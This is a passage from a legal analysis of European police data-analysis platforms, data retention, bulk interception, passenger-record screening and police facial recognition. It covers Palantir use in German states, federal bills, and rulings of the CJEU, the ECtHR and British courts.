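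Kurz and colleagues infer that officers use the software for everyday police work and not just for grave cases. That is plausible, but the number of analyses doesn't prove it. About 2,000 officers have access, so each would run seven or eight analyses a year on average, and a detective who works on organised crime could easily need that many for serious cases. An independent check of the reasons for a random sample of searches would be much better evidence.

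The reporters also found that the police feed the platform as much data as before the judgment. The police reportedly restricted only what officers see, so the software hides some hits but still processes the underlying records. If so, the police have addressed only part of the court's concern, because the court considers the processing itself an interference, even for people the software never flags.

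Hiding hits reduces the burden on those people, as long as the hidden records do not affect what officers can see. Suppose only a witness statement links two men. An officer who cannot open the statement might still see a line between the men on her screen and investigate them because of it.

The chief digital officer of Hesse's police has warned of a "large capability gap" without Palantir's help. The warning explains why the police want to keep the software, but it doesn't address the claim about hidden records. Kurz and colleagues read the remark as a sign of dependence. They argue that Palantir's own data formats make it hard to switch systems, so the police might keep using software with known defects. Dependence can also help a state in court, as it helped Hesse in 2023.

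### Permanent data pools

The new laws also let police keep merged files in a permanent pool, a practice Botta criticises. Neither the existing nor the planned powers set conditions for which records may enter the pool or limit how long they stay there, and Botta considers this alone enough to make the powers unconstitutional. In Hesse, the only time limit Kurz and colleagues found is for traffic data, which police may normally keep for two years.

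A woman who reports a stolen handbag will have a record in police files. If the police link their files separately for each case and then delete the linked copy, the software reads her record only when the files containing it are relevant to a case. In a permanent pool, every search may cover her record, which at Hesse's rate would mean up to 30,000 searches in two years. According to Kurz and colleagues, the software also re-analyses the pool whenever the system changes, without any request from an officer.

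The best argument for a permanent pool is speed. If a man drives a van into a crowd and officers find two phones in it, they need to know within minutes whether the numbers appear in any other file, because an accomplice may be about to attack. Assembling the data only then could take too long. This is a strong reason to keep some data ready, but a suspected extremist's phone number is far more likely to help than the handbag report. Botta's storage conditions would let parliament keep the phone number and leave out the handbag report, though police would occasionally miss a useful record.

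### Bavaria and North Rhine-Westphalia

According to GFF, Bavaria's police used VeRA, their Palantir platform, for at least a year without a legal basis. Article 61a of the state's police law now provides one. GFF objects that the software links vast amounts of data, including data on people who gave the police no reason to investigate them. Its complaint therefore raises much the same issue that Hesse lost on in 2023.

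In October 2022, GFF filed a complaint against North Rhine-Westphalia's power to analyse data. The state amended the law extensively in late 2025, and in February 2026 the court declined to hear the complaint, which had been pending for more than three years. The state's police may still use Gotham. The refusal does not mean that the new law is constitutional, because GFF had challenged the old one. Since the legislature changed the law before the court reviewed it, anyone who wants a ruling on the new version will probably have to start again.

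| Complaint | Lodged | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Hesse II (1 BvR 1557/24) | June 2024 | Pending; the court has sent it to the other parties |
| Bavaria, Article 61a | July 2025 | Pending |
| North Rhine-Westphalia | October 2022 | Not accepted for decision, February 2026 |

### The federal bills

A first federal attempt failed in 2024. The government proposed a security package after several terrorist attacks, but the package met opposition in the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, and then the coalition collapsed. The next government tried again with three bills. The main one, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse in der Polizeiarbeit* (2026), contains the parts of the police package that do not need the Bundesrat's consent. A companion bill deals with international terrorism, and the third amends the code of criminal procedure.

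The main bill would let the BKA merge and analyse all the data it may access for its tasks. To use this power for prevention, the BKA must have facts indicating that a person will commit a listed offence within a foreseeable time and in a way that is at least roughly clear. The offence must threaten the security of the state, someone's life, limb or liberty, or valuable property that the public has an interest in preserving. Most of this test comes directly from the court's definition of an identifiable danger. The property criterion is more doubtful, though judges could limit it to property such as power stations.

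The threshold for using AI analysis to solve crimes is easier to challenge. The BKA would need to suspect an offence on the list for phone taps, and the offence would have to be serious in the individual case. In 2025 the court ruled that some offences on that list, such as distributing propaganda for banned organisations, cannot justify spyware because their maximum sentences are too low. The list is therefore too long if the judges consider AI analysis of police files as intrusive as spyware, but it may survive if they compare the analysis to a phone tap.

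| Issue | 2023 judgment | Hesse | Main federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Parliament must limit them if the threshold is low | Most police data | All data the BKA may access, subject to purpose limitation |
| Self-learning systems | Only with an identifiable danger and special safeguards | Allowed since December 2024 | Not excluded |
| Discrimination | The law must guard against it | Police must prevent discriminatory algorithms | The same duty in the same words |
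| Records of use | Officers must give written reasons for their choice of data | Log of access | Log of access, processing steps and the person targeted |

The BKA could also use personal data to train software, including self-learning systems, if it needs unaltered data or if anonymising them would take too much effort. It could send data to private companies for this purpose, in Germany or abroad, as long as the staff who receive them are bound to secrecy. Data from bugged homes and hacked computers would be excluded. Kurz and colleagues raise a problem that applies here too: nobody can fully remove a person's data from a model trained on them. Someone who later proves that a police record was wrong could have it corrected, but the model might keep what it learned from the error.

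The bill is unclear about whether the BKA may keep a permanent pool of data. Its wording requires a suspicion or a danger for merging data as well as for analysing them, which could mean that the BKA has to build a new pool for each case. But the same provision lets investigators reuse merged data and sets no date for deleting them, so the government probably intends the pool to be permanent.

Senior BKA officials, not a judge, would order the analysis. In *Der Staat als digitaler Vasall*, Brüning (2026) criticises the criminal procedure bill for not requiring a judge's order and for setting thresholds that she considers too low. The 2023 judgment supports the first criticism less than the second, because the court accepted random checks as a form of oversight. Brüning also warns that platforms such as Gotham increasingly help determine which patterns count as suspicious. In *Wegducken vor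 den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*, Rohrbach (2026) argues that the bills for the BKA and the federal police leave open how to prevent discrimination, keep humans in control and give people an effective legal remedy.

### Searching the internet for a face

The main bill would also let the BKA compare a photograph of a wanted person with pictures that anyone can find on the internet. The BKA would have to suspect a significant offence or have facts showing that someone will commit one, and other methods would have to be hopeless or much harder. It could also use the method to identify or find people who are not suspects. The bill forbids comparison with live images and requires the BKA to delete the data afterwards unless they provide a lead. The BKA would need a court order only if it had the comparison done outside the EU.

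The deletion rule may protect people less than it seems to. A search engine for faces needs a database of faces before anyone can search it. At a Bundestag hearing on 21 September 2026, the BKA's vice-president, Martina Link, said that police could use outside companies such as PimEyes instead of collecting the pictures themselves, which the EU's AI Act forbids. But the company would keep its database after the BKA had deleted its own copy. Pia Sombetzki of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch told the hearing that people would have to assume their faces were in such a database.

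The government relies on earlier judgments about video surveillance and number-plate scanners. Markus Löffelmann, a law professor at a federal university for public officials, told the hearing that these judgments do not apply to face searches. He has a good point, because a number-plate scanner checks the cars that pass one camera, whereas a face search can cover anyone who has appeared in a picture online.

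### The police case and the hearing

The government justifies the bills by citing Islamist terrorism, attacks on infrastructure that have caused long power cuts, violent lone attackers, and organised crime. The detectives' association BDK argues that the police have enough information but cannot evaluate it because it is scattered over separate systems (BDK 2026). In a separate statement, it also welcomes the criminal procedure bill, arguing that offenders now work in networks and across borders (BDK 2026).

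This account of the problem is convincing, but the evidence that the software solves it is much weaker. Kurz and colleagues know of no public evaluation or scientific study of Hesse's platform, even though the police have had it since 2017, and they rightly say that anecdotes about successful searches cannot replace one. An evaluation could compare similar investigations with and without the platform, and count how many led to an arrest or prevented an attack and how many innocent people the police looked into.

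Eight experts spoke at the September hearing. The Bundestag's *Geteiltes Echo zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse* (2026) reports that their views ranged from approval to complete rejection. In *Sachverständige halten Gesetzentwürfe für verfassungswidrig*, Köver (2026) reports for the digital rights news site netzpolitik.org that almost everyone except the police representatives wanted changes. Link praised the bills for not tying the police to a particular technology. Löffelmann said the rules on data analysis still needed basic work, and called such analysis probably the most powerful tool legislators had had to decide on in 25 years.

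Link's praise points to the main legal risk. A law that names no technology stays useful as software improves, but the broader its wording, the more intrusive the analysis judges must assume it allows.

The Bundestag has apparently not yet held a final vote on the three bills. The Bundesrat raised no objections to the main one on 12 June (Bundesrat, 2026). Opponents had collected more than 167,000 signatures by the first reading in July (Baack, *Mehr als 167.000 Unterschriften gegen das Überwachungspaket*, 2026). On 20 October, the Bundestag's *Befugnisse zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (2026) still described the powers as "planned". Parliament passed a new Federal Police Act on 25 September (n-tv, *Bundespolizei bekommt neue Befugnisse*, 2026), but that is a separate law.

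If the bills pass, the government expects to spend about 20 million euros a year in 2027 and 2028 on building the analysis system, plus running costs that rise to 27 million euros a year by 2030. If a court found fault with the law some years later, the police would already rely on the system, as the police in Hesse did on theirs.

### Repair instead of prohibition

Bäuerle observes that the court had already demanded corrections in nearly three dozen earlier rulings on the data powers of security agencies, and that in 2023 it again declined to reject the power altogether. This record can be read as the court restraining surveillance without banning it. Hesse's law of 2018 required only a "justified individual case", whereas the federal bill of 2026 would require facts about a particular person and a foreseeable crime. A police force that followed the federal rule could not search its files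 just to find people who looked suspicious.

The 2023 judgment can also be read as instructions for legalising police data analysis platforms. After the ruling, Peglow, who chairs the BDK, called on the state interior ministers to pass laws as quickly as possible so that police could run such platforms constitutionally. Intelligence law provides a similar example. In 2022 the court struck down important parts of Bavaria's intelligence law, and Humanistische Union's *Erfolg für die Bürgerrechte* describes a familiar pattern in which parliaments ignore objections until the court intervenes. On 13 November 2026 the Bundestag passed a reform of federal intelligence law by 308 votes to 190. According to the Bundestag's *Gesetzentwurf zur Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts* (2026), the reform is meant to strengthen the services and carry out the court's requirements.

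Copying judgments into statutes also creates a practical problem. DPolG, a police union that says officers urgently need the analysis tools, complains that laws written this way scatter new definitions of danger, some of them unexplained, across many provisions. Officers who cannot understand these thresholds are unlikely to apply them correctly.

Most police tools can be used proportionately if the purpose is grave enough. An outright ban would follow only if no purpose could justify the tool, or if it always intruded on the core of private life. The judges' preference for repair therefore does not by itself show that they are too lenient.

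The slow pace of court rulings supports the second reading better. GFF waited from 2019 to 2023 for a ruling on Hesse's first law, and in autumn 2026 was still waiting for one on its replacement. The police have been able to use the platform throughout, so a legislature that passes too broad a law risks little more than having to rewrite it.

The judgment has probably had more effect on when police may use the software than on what the software may do. In Hesse II, the court could decide whether a law with a high enough threshold for use must also limit data and methods, a question it left open in 2023.

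## European courts on bulk surveillance and passenger screening

Germany's police platforms analyse records that the police already hold. Phone companies, internet providers and airlines hold far more, and European governments have often ordered them to keep or hand over the records of all their customers. This is a form of bulk surveillance, in which the state collects or screens data about many people without needing grounds to suspect each of them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) at first rejected general storage of communications records, but later allowed it on conditions when states cited national security. The European Court of Human Rights never banned bulk interception by intelligence services, and in 2021 it set out the safeguards it requires.

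### Everyone's phone records

After bombings in Madrid and London, a 2006 EU directive required phone and internet companies to store traffic and location data for six months to two years, though not the content of calls and messages. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the CJEU declared the directive invalid because it went beyond what was strictly necessary to fight serious crime. The directive covered practically everyone in the EU, including people with no link to any offence, and put no real limits on who could look at the data.

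Several states kept their own retention laws. Tele2, a Swedish phone company, stopped storing the data after the judgment, and the country's regulator ordered it to start again. In *Tele2/Watson* (2016), which joined Tele2's case with a British one, the CJEU held that national laws could not require general and indiscriminate retention either, even to fight serious crime. They could require only targeted retention, such as storing data from people or places with some connection to serious crime.

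The CJEU insisted on a link between the people whose data companies store and the crimes the state wants to fight. The police have a strong objection to such targeting, which is that nobody can know in advance whose data will be needed. If a body is found in a wood in March, detectives want to know which phones were nearby in February. The court required the link because this argument has no natural limit, since almost any record of anybody might one day help to solve a crime.

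### The national security exception

Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. Several governments argued that EU privacy law therefore did not apply when companies stored data for the intelligence services. The CJEU rejected this argument in two judgments of 6 October 2020 on British, French and Belgian law. According to its press release on both judgments, *The Court of Justice confirms that EU law precludes national legislation* (2020), EU law applies whenever a state obliges a company to store communications data or pass them to an intelligence service.

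If an intelligence service taps a cable itself, without ordering a company to process anything, the EU's directive on privacy in electronic communications does not apply. The service must then comply with the national constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights. A government can therefore affect which court reviews its surveillance by deciding who collects the data.

The CJEU rejected the governments' argument about jurisdiction but made significant concessions to them on substance. It kept its ban on general data retention as the rule and added exceptions that depend on the type of data and the purpose of retaining it.

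| What a state may order | Main conditions in the 2020 judgments |
|---|---|
| Storing everyone's traffic and location data | A serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable; a time limit, which the state may extend; binding review by a court or independent body |
| Storing such data for certain groups or areas | Serious crime or serious threats to public security; objective and non-discriminatory selection; a time limit |
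| Storing the IP addresses from which people go online | Only for as long as strictly necessary |
| Storing users' names and similar identity data | No specific time limit |
| Freezing data that a company already holds | A serious offence or an attack on national security that has happened or that the state reasonably suspects |
| Collecting data in real time | A valid reason to suspect the person of involvement in terrorism; prior review |

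During a serious threat to national security, a state may also run automated analysis on the traffic and location data of all users. The CJEU requires the threat to be real, but the state need not know of a particular planned attack. The German court was stricter about the search for "sleepers", for which it required a specific danger. A country that suffers regular terrorist attacks could meet the CJEU's test for years.

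France has used the exception in this way. In April 2021 its highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, accepted that the terrorist threat justified storing everyone's data, and that October the government ordered companies by decree to keep the data for a year. The government renewed the order in the following years. The Conseil d'État also let police access the stored data when they investigated serious crime. In a 2022 case from Ireland, the CJEU ruled out that use because data stored for an emergency would otherwise be used for ordinary policing.

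The CJEU does not let national courts keep an unlawful retention law in force temporarily, as the German court did with Hesse's law on data analysis. However, whether prosecutors can still use the evidence depends mostly on national law. EU law requires criminal courts to disregard it only if defendants cannot comment on it effectively. A conviction may therefore survive even though the state unlawfully required the data to be stored, which gives governments less reason to comply.

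### IP addresses and copyright

On 30 April 2024 the CJEU relaxed its position again, in a case about online copyright infringement. Organisations acting for copyright holders collect the IP addresses of people who illegally share films and music. A French authority then asks internet providers which customer was using each address, sends warnings, and can refer repeat offenders to prosecutors. Four associations, including the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, challenged the decree that allows this.

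In *Combating criminal offences and interference with fundamental rights* (2024), the CJEU held that states may require providers to store everyone's IP addresses to fight crime in general, no longer only serious crime. The court reasoned that a name attached to an IP address reveals little if nobody can combine it with other information.

The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Full Court) of 30 April 2024* (2024) sets conditions meant to prevent such combinations. Providers must keep identity data, IP addresses, and traffic and location data in "genuinely watertight" separation. Officials may use an IP address only to identify its holder and may not track which pages the person visits. An independent body must regularly check the authority's computer system.

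The judges worried that, although one film title reveals little about the person who shared it, a list of fifteen might suggest their politics or sexual orientation. When the same person infringes copyright again, officials therefore need approval from a court or independent body before they link the person's name to the titles, and a machine may not make that decision alone.

La Quadrature du Net called the judgment a major U-turn. In *Surveillance and Hadopi* (2024), the group said that governments had deliberately ignored the earlier rulings for a decade and that police had now won. It also objected that authorities could get the data without prior review. That is true of first warnings, but the objection leaves out the rule for repeat offenders. eucrim's *ECJ Ruled on Data Retention of IP Addresses in Piracy Cases* more cautiously describes a partial departure from the strict approach.

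The charge that governments defied the court is partly fair. Sweden ordered Tele2 to resume storing data after the 2014 judgment, and France turned an emergency exception into a yearly routine. But this resistance does not fully explain why the court changed course. An IP address may be the only lead when someone commits an offence entirely online, so a court can reasonably treat it differently from a record of someone's movements over a year.

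### Retention laws in 2026

Belgium shows how long the exchange between court and legislature can last. Its Constitutional Court annulled several provisions of a 2016 retention law because of the CJEU's 2020 ruling. Parliament passed a new law in 2022, five legal actions followed, and the Constitutional Court sent questions to the CJEU.

On 3 September 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges but does not bind them, proposed extending the 2024 reasoning to all traffic and location data. According to the CJEU's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026), he would allow general retention if watertight separation ruled out precise conclusions about people's private lives throughout the storage period. He still considered the Belgian law unlawful because it covers a very broad set of data without requiring real separation, and lets providers decide in some cases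 what to keep and for how long.

If the judges follow him, little may remain of the ban in *Tele2/Watson*. Separation also works less well for location data than for IP addresses. If a company stores a phone's movements in one file and the owner's name in another, the first file still shows where the phone spends each night and each working day. Often only one person lives at the first address and works at the second, so the movements alone can identify the owner. To actually meet the condition, companies would have to break up the location data itself, which would make the data less useful to the police.

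After the CJEU rejected Germany's previous data retention law in 2022, the German government proposed a narrower bill that would make internet providers store for three months which customer had which IP address (Nicolas 2026, *Bundesregierung*). The bill leaves out records of calls and movements, so it probably fits EU law better than the previous law did. The government would still have to justify the three months as strictly necessary.

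Kurmann (2026), in *Sicherheit versus Freiheit*, calls the bill Germany's third attempt at data retention and reports that experts doubt it will work. Experts at a parliamentary hearing on 7 October disagreed sharply about the bill, according to the Bundestag's *Sachverständige uneins bei geplanter IP-Adressspeicherung* (2026). The bill was still before parliament on 16 November, when the Piratenpartei, a small opposition party, used *Quick Freeze statt Generalverdacht* (2026) to urge members to reject it. Under "quick freeze", providers preserve data only once there is a suspicion. This spares people who are not under suspicion, but it cannot recover records that a provider has already deleted.

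The EU may also pass a new law. *CJEU saved the HADOPI* (2025), an analysis by the digital rights network EDRi, said the European Commission was expected to propose one in 2026.

### Bulk interception in Strasbourg

The European Court of Human Rights has reviewed a kind of surveillance that can fall outside EU law. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for American intelligence, revealed that Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, was tapping internet cables and searching the traffic. Campaign groups and journalists complained to the court, and in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021) its Grand Chamber held that bulk interception does not in itself violate the right to private life.

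The British government argued that bulk interception is meant to find unknown threats, so requiring suspicion against each person, as for an ordinary phone tap, would end it. David Anderson, then the independent reviewer of terrorism laws, had studied secret case files in 2016 and concluded that other methods often could not replace bulk interception. The judges accepted that states may choose to use it, but left them less freedom in how they run it.

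They divided interception into four stages, and considered the intrusion more serious at each one:

1. The service intercepts large volumes of communications and stores them briefly.
2. Software searches them with selectors, such as an email address or a phone number.
3. Analysts examine what the software has picked out.
4. The service keeps the results, uses them and may share them.

A body independent of the government must authorise a bulk surveillance operation at the outset, the service must assess necessity and proportionality at each stage, and independent bodies must supervise the operation and review it afterwards. Britain did not meet these requirements because a minister issued the warrants, warrant applications did not specify the categories of selectors, and analysts could use selectors linked to a particular person without prior internal approval. The court also found a violation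 of press freedom because Britain did too little to protect journalists' confidential material.

Judge Pinto de Albuquerque agreed that Britain had violated the Convention but thought the court had conceded far too much. He warned that it had opened the gates to an electronic "Big Brother" in Europe, because the state would treat everyone as a potential suspect instead of looking for an identifiable one. The majority also found the existing rules on material received from foreign services sufficient. He and four other judges dissented, wanting safeguards as strict as those for Britain's own interception. Their point is good, because a government could otherwise obtain from an ally what it may not collect itself.

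Pinto de Albuquerque's wider objection is harder to assess, because a suspicion requirement would protect far more people but would also end a method that a reviewer with access to the files had found valuable. The weaker part of the majority's reasoning is its assumption that intrusion is lower before a human reads anything. That assumption was plausible for a program that only looks for a phone number, but it is much less plausible for software that can understand every message it scans.

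The judgment changed less in Britain than its tone suggests, because Parliament had already replaced the law in 2016 with one that requires judicial commissioners to approve ministers' warrants.

### German intelligence abroad

A year earlier, the German Federal Constitutional Court had considered whether German basic rights protect foreigners abroad from German surveillance. The Federal Intelligence Service (BND) was searching communications between foreigners abroad, and journalists working outside Germany challenged the practice. The government argued that people with no connection to Germany could not rely on those rights.

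On 19 May 2020 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that the basic rights bind the BND, the foreign intelligence service, even when it monitors foreigners abroad. Article 1(3) of the Basic Law, which binds German state authority to those rights, does not mention a border. An Afghan journalist in Kabul can therefore rely on telecommunications privacy and press freedom against the BND, although she could not demand that Germany protect her from her own government. The judges added that a state could otherwise escape its constitution by having its intelligence services act abroad. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights similarly held, in *Wieder and Guarnieri v. the United Kingdom*, that people living abroad can complain about interception by GCHQ.

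The court allowed the BND to search foreign communications without suspicion because a government needs information about the world to act in it, and because the service cannot arrest anyone. But it required the law to limit the purposes of the searches and the volume of data, protect journalists and lawyers, restrict sharing with foreign services, and provide for continuous independent oversight. The court let the old rules stay in force until the end of 2021. Parliament responded by creating an Independent Control Council, which includes former federal judges and reviews the BND's measures in advance.

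### How states screen air passengers

A 2016 EU directive subjects air passengers to bulk screening. It requires airlines to send booking data, known as passenger name records, to a special unit in each country for every flight into or out of the EU. A record may include the itinerary, contact details, means of payment, luggage and travel agent. The unit receives it 24 to 48 hours before departure, according to the European Commission (2020).

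The unit's software compares the record with databases, such as lists of wanted people, and with criteria that describe suspicious travel. The Commission's examples of suspicious travel are taking a longer and more expensive route than a tourist would, carrying luggage that does not suit the length of the trip, and booking through an agency that traffickers use. If the software finds a match, an official checks it and decides whether to pass it to the police or another authority.

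The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged the national law implementing the directive. In the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022), the judges found that the system seriously interferes with privacy and data protection because it is "continuous, untargeted and systematic", but they upheld the directive. Unlike the phone records in *Digital Rights Ireland*, the passenger data mainly concern one part of life, and the judges thought that screening only some groups of passengers would let dangerous people avoid the checks.

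The evidence that the system works is limited. The Commission described cases in which the system had helped, including the arrest of a suspect in a kidnapping that ended in the victim's death, and the court accepted the Commission's findings. The EDPB (2021), the board of the EU's data protection authorities, counted only thirteen case studies and noted that details were missing. In at least one case, an ordinary border check would have found the suspect, a fugitive convicted of a drug offence, without the system.

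### The errors in 100,000 passengers

The court wrote that when officials checked the people the software had identified in 2018 and 2019, at least five out of six were false matches. It based this on the Commission's percentages.

| Out of 100,000 passengers | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by software | 250 | 590 |
| Dismissed by officials after a check | 210 | 480 |
| Passed on to the authorities | 40 | 110 |
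| Share of flagged passengers dismissed | 84% | 81% |

Five out of six is 83.3 per cent, so the court's statement fits 2018 but slightly overstates the errors in 2019, by more than rounding in the published percentages can explain. The difference does not affect the legal argument, because an error rate of about four out of five would still be high.

Officials had only decided that the authorities should look more closely at the 110 passengers in 2019, not all of whom were criminals. If one in ten of those cases had led to an arrest, the software would have flagged 590 people to find 11. The figures also do not show how many dangerous passengers the software missed.

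The EDPB applied the 2019 rates to 924 million passengers a year and estimated that the software would flag about 5.45 million, of whom officials would have cleared 4.44 million. The estimate is rough because it combines rates from one year with traffic from another and counts frequent flyers each time they fly. The board blamed the errors partly on airline data, which does not always include a date of birth, so the software may confuse a passenger with a wanted person of the same name.

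The CJEU held that these errors made the system less useful but not unsuitable. Its suitability depended essentially on the human checks that followed. These checks by officials protect passengers, and without them the court might not have accepted the screening at all.

### Why the court barred self-learning systems

The directive allows screening against "pre-determined" criteria. The judges held that this word excludes self-learning systems that can change the assessment process, the criteria or their weighting without human intervention or review.

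For example, officials might write a rule that flags passengers who pay cash the day before departure and take no luggage on a two-week trip. A self-learning system might then start treating a certain meal request as a sign of risk because passengers who made it had been arrested more often. Nobody would have decided to do this, and the meal might reveal the passenger's religion. The court forbids criteria that put people at a particular disadvantage because of religion, ethnic origin or similar characteristics, even if the wording is neutral.

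A second argument is that the official's check means little if nobody can tell why a program flagged a passenger. The passenger may also lose the right to an effective remedy under Article 47 of the Charter, because she cannot show that the result was discriminatory. This opacity also worried the German judges in 2023.

The scope of the ban depends on which argument is given more weight. Patrick Breyer, then a member of the European Parliament, read the ruling as excluding any "black box" machine learning that assigns risk scores (Breyer, in *Court ruling on passenger data*). The court's definition is narrower. It refers to systems that can change their own criteria, so a model that has finished learning might fall outside it, as under the German rules. But the argument about remedies still applies to such a model if officials cannot understand its results, so Breyer's reading fits the court's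 reasons better than its definition.

Officials can probably still use machine learning to look for patterns in old records if they examine each proposed criterion and decide themselves whether to adopt it. The directive allows them to analyse stored data to improve the criteria. The EU legislature could also delete the word "pre-determined" from the directive, but the right to a remedy would still apply.

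### What the human check must do

An official must examine every match individually. The unit may pass a match on only if this check produces a reasonable suspicion of terrorism or serious crime, and it must hold back results that it has reason to think are discriminatory. States must give officials clear criteria for these checks, and units must document each check. If the official and the software disagree, the authorities must prefer the official's result where appropriate.

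Authorities need not tell passengers the exact criteria during the administrative procedure, since smugglers could then avoid matching them. Passengers must still be able to understand how the criteria and the program work well enough to decide whether to sue. If a passenger sues, the court must be able to examine the criteria and the program. The passenger must also be able to examine them, except where state security is at risk.

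These rules are demanding for a large system. The EDPB estimates that officials across the EU would check about 15,000 matches a day. At ten minutes each, that would take about 2,500 hours a day. An official who rushes may approve the software's suggestions without properly checking them. More accurate software could make this worse, because people who rarely see a mistake may stop looking for one. The court required states to provide enough staff and resources, but it cannot easily verify how carefully each official checks the matches.

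### Limits on the rest of the system

The judges also narrowed the directive by interpretation. Units may compare passengers' data only with databases of wanted or flagged people and objects, which rules out data mining in intelligence files. The crimes they target must be serious and have at least an indirect link to air travel. Intelligence services may not use the records for general monitoring, and authorities need new facts and normally independent approval to check a passenger again after the flight. According to Breyer, units may in principle keep the data for no more than six months, although the directive says five years.

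For flights within the EU, the court applied its test from 2020. A state that faces a genuine and present or foreseeable terrorist threat may screen all such flights for a limited period, subject to binding review, and may extend that period while the threat lasts. Other states may screen only selected routes, travel patterns or airports where specific indications justify it. In October 2023 the Belgian Constitutional Court applied the ruling and annulled parts of the Belgian law.

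## Police facial recognition in Europe

With facial recognition, police can identify someone who has only walked past a camera or appeared in another person's photograph, whereas an air passenger has at least given her name to the airline. Since 2020, courts in Strasbourg and London and a data protection authority in Vienna have ruled on the technology. They disagree mainly about who must write the rules for it and how much those rules must restrict the police.

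### How face matching works

The software turns a face into a set of numbers, called a template, and compares it with the templates of known people. Each comparison produces a score that measures how alike the two faces are. If the score reaches a threshold that the police or the supplier chose, the software reports a possible match.

In live facial recognition, cameras scan the faces of everyone who passes, and software compares them with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. In retrospective facial recognition, officers take an existing picture, perhaps from a shop's camera, and search a database of stored faces for the same person.

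With a higher threshold, the software flags fewer innocent people but misses more wanted people. As in the German search for "sleepers", even a small error rate can produce many false matches when the number of comparisons is large. If the software wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons, ten searches of a database of 600,000 faces would produce about six false matches. A live system that compared 500,000 passers-by with a watchlist of 800 people would produce about 400.

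### A protester on the Moscow metro

On 23 August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist who faced up to five years in prison for peaceful protests. Police found photographs and a video of Glukhin on a public Telegram channel. Nothing in them revealed his name, but the police identified him in less than two days and arrested him at a metro station a week after the protest. A court fined him 20,000 roubles (about 283 euros), holding that he should have notified the authorities in advance because the cardboard figure was a "quickly (de)assembled object".

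In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the police had used facial recognition to find Glukhin, although he could not prove it because Russian law did not require them to record its use. The court noted that the government neither denied using it nor explained how else officers had found him so quickly. Without this approach to evidence, a state could defeat most such complaints by keeping no records.

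The judges found a legal basis for the search in Russian law but strongly doubted that it was precise enough, because it seemed to allow biometric searches in connection with any court proceedings. They decided the case on whether the search was necessary. They considered facial recognition particularly intrusive and demanded the highest level of justification for live use. The images also revealed Glukhin's political opinions, which the Convention protects more strongly than ordinary data. The state could cite only a minor offence by a man who had not endangered anyone or damaged anything. The judges therefore saw no "pressing social need" to use the technology against him.

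The judges added that such searches could deter people from protesting. Like the German judges in 1983, they were predicting behaviour, but their decision hardly depends on that prediction, because the police had already arrested a man for a peaceful protest.

Cocito (2024) notes that the judgment in *Glukhin v. Russia* does not treat facial recognition as inconsistent with fundamental rights. The judges expressly left open whether police may use it in general, and accepted that fighting terrorism and organised crime depends heavily on modern techniques. Police looking for a murder suspect could easily argue that their case is different from Glukhin's.

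The court awarded Glukhin 9,800 euros in compensation. The judgment probably changed little in Moscow, where more than 220,000 cameras had live facial recognition by 2022. Russia had left the Convention in September 2022, and its government had already stopped communicating with the court.

### South Wales: who is on the list, and where

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, was near South Wales Police's live facial recognition cameras twice, in the city centre just before Christmas 2017 and at a defence exhibition the following March. He was not on a watchlist. The force used the technology about 50 times in two years and may have scanned 500,000 faces.

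Bridges lost his first case but won on three of five grounds on appeal. According to the Court of Appeal's summary of the judgment, *The Queen (on the application of Edward Bridges) v The Chief Constable* (2020), the force had no clear guidance on where officers could use the cameras or whom they could put on a watchlist. The lists could include people "of possible interest" for intelligence purposes, a phrase that covers almost anyone. The judges held that this left officers too much discretion, so the interference with private life was not "in accordance with the law".

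The force had also broken its statutory duty to consider equality, because it had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The judges had no clear evidence of such bias. The third successful ground was that the force had wrongly assumed in its data protection assessment that it was not infringing the right to private life.

Bridges lost on proportionality. The judges weighed the system's potentially great benefits against its effect on him, which they considered minor. The German Federal Constitutional Court, which considers how many people a measure affects, would probably have given much more weight to the scanning of half a million faces. But the burden on each passer-by is small if the software deletes the scan immediately and nobody stops them.

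The court declared that the force had acted unlawfully. It did not forbid the technology, so police could continue using it once they had better rules.

### Error rates by group

The burden is larger for people whom the software wrongly matches, and some groups may face this more often than others. Britain's National Physical Laboratory, a public research institute, tested the retrospective software that police used to search their national database and published its results in December 2025. It measured how often the software returned a wrong person when the right one was not in the database. At a low threshold, the rates were:

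| Group | Searches that returned a wrong person |
|---|---|
| White people | 0.04% |
| Asian people | 4.0% |
| Black people | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

A search for a Black woman was about 250 times as likely to produce a false match as a search for a white person. An officer who checks the pictures can reject many of these matches, but she has to tell apart two faces that the software rated as similar.

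Live cameras use different software, so these figures do not apply to them. In 2023 the laboratory tested the live system of the London and South Wales forces and found no statistically significant difference in false alerts between ethnic groups at the match threshold the forces normally used. At lower thresholds, the system produced more false alerts for Black people than for people in other groups. A rule against biased software therefore needs to cover the threshold as well as the software itself.

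The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) describes a new retrospective program, available to forces from 2027, as highly accurate and "without bias", but gives no error rates to support these claims.

### London: a clearer policy

The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, had to defend its facial recognition rules after a false match. On 23 February 2024, its cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, to a picture of his brother. According to *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), officers doubted that he was the wanted man but still questioned him, made him prove his identity and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints.

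Thompson sued with Silkie Carlo, who directs the campaign group Big Brother Watch. Before any judge ruled on the merits, the force reviewed its policy, issued a new one in September 2024, and also paid Thompson a settlement. According to Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight*, the new policy removed broad watchlist categories such as "victims" and "associates" of other people on the list.

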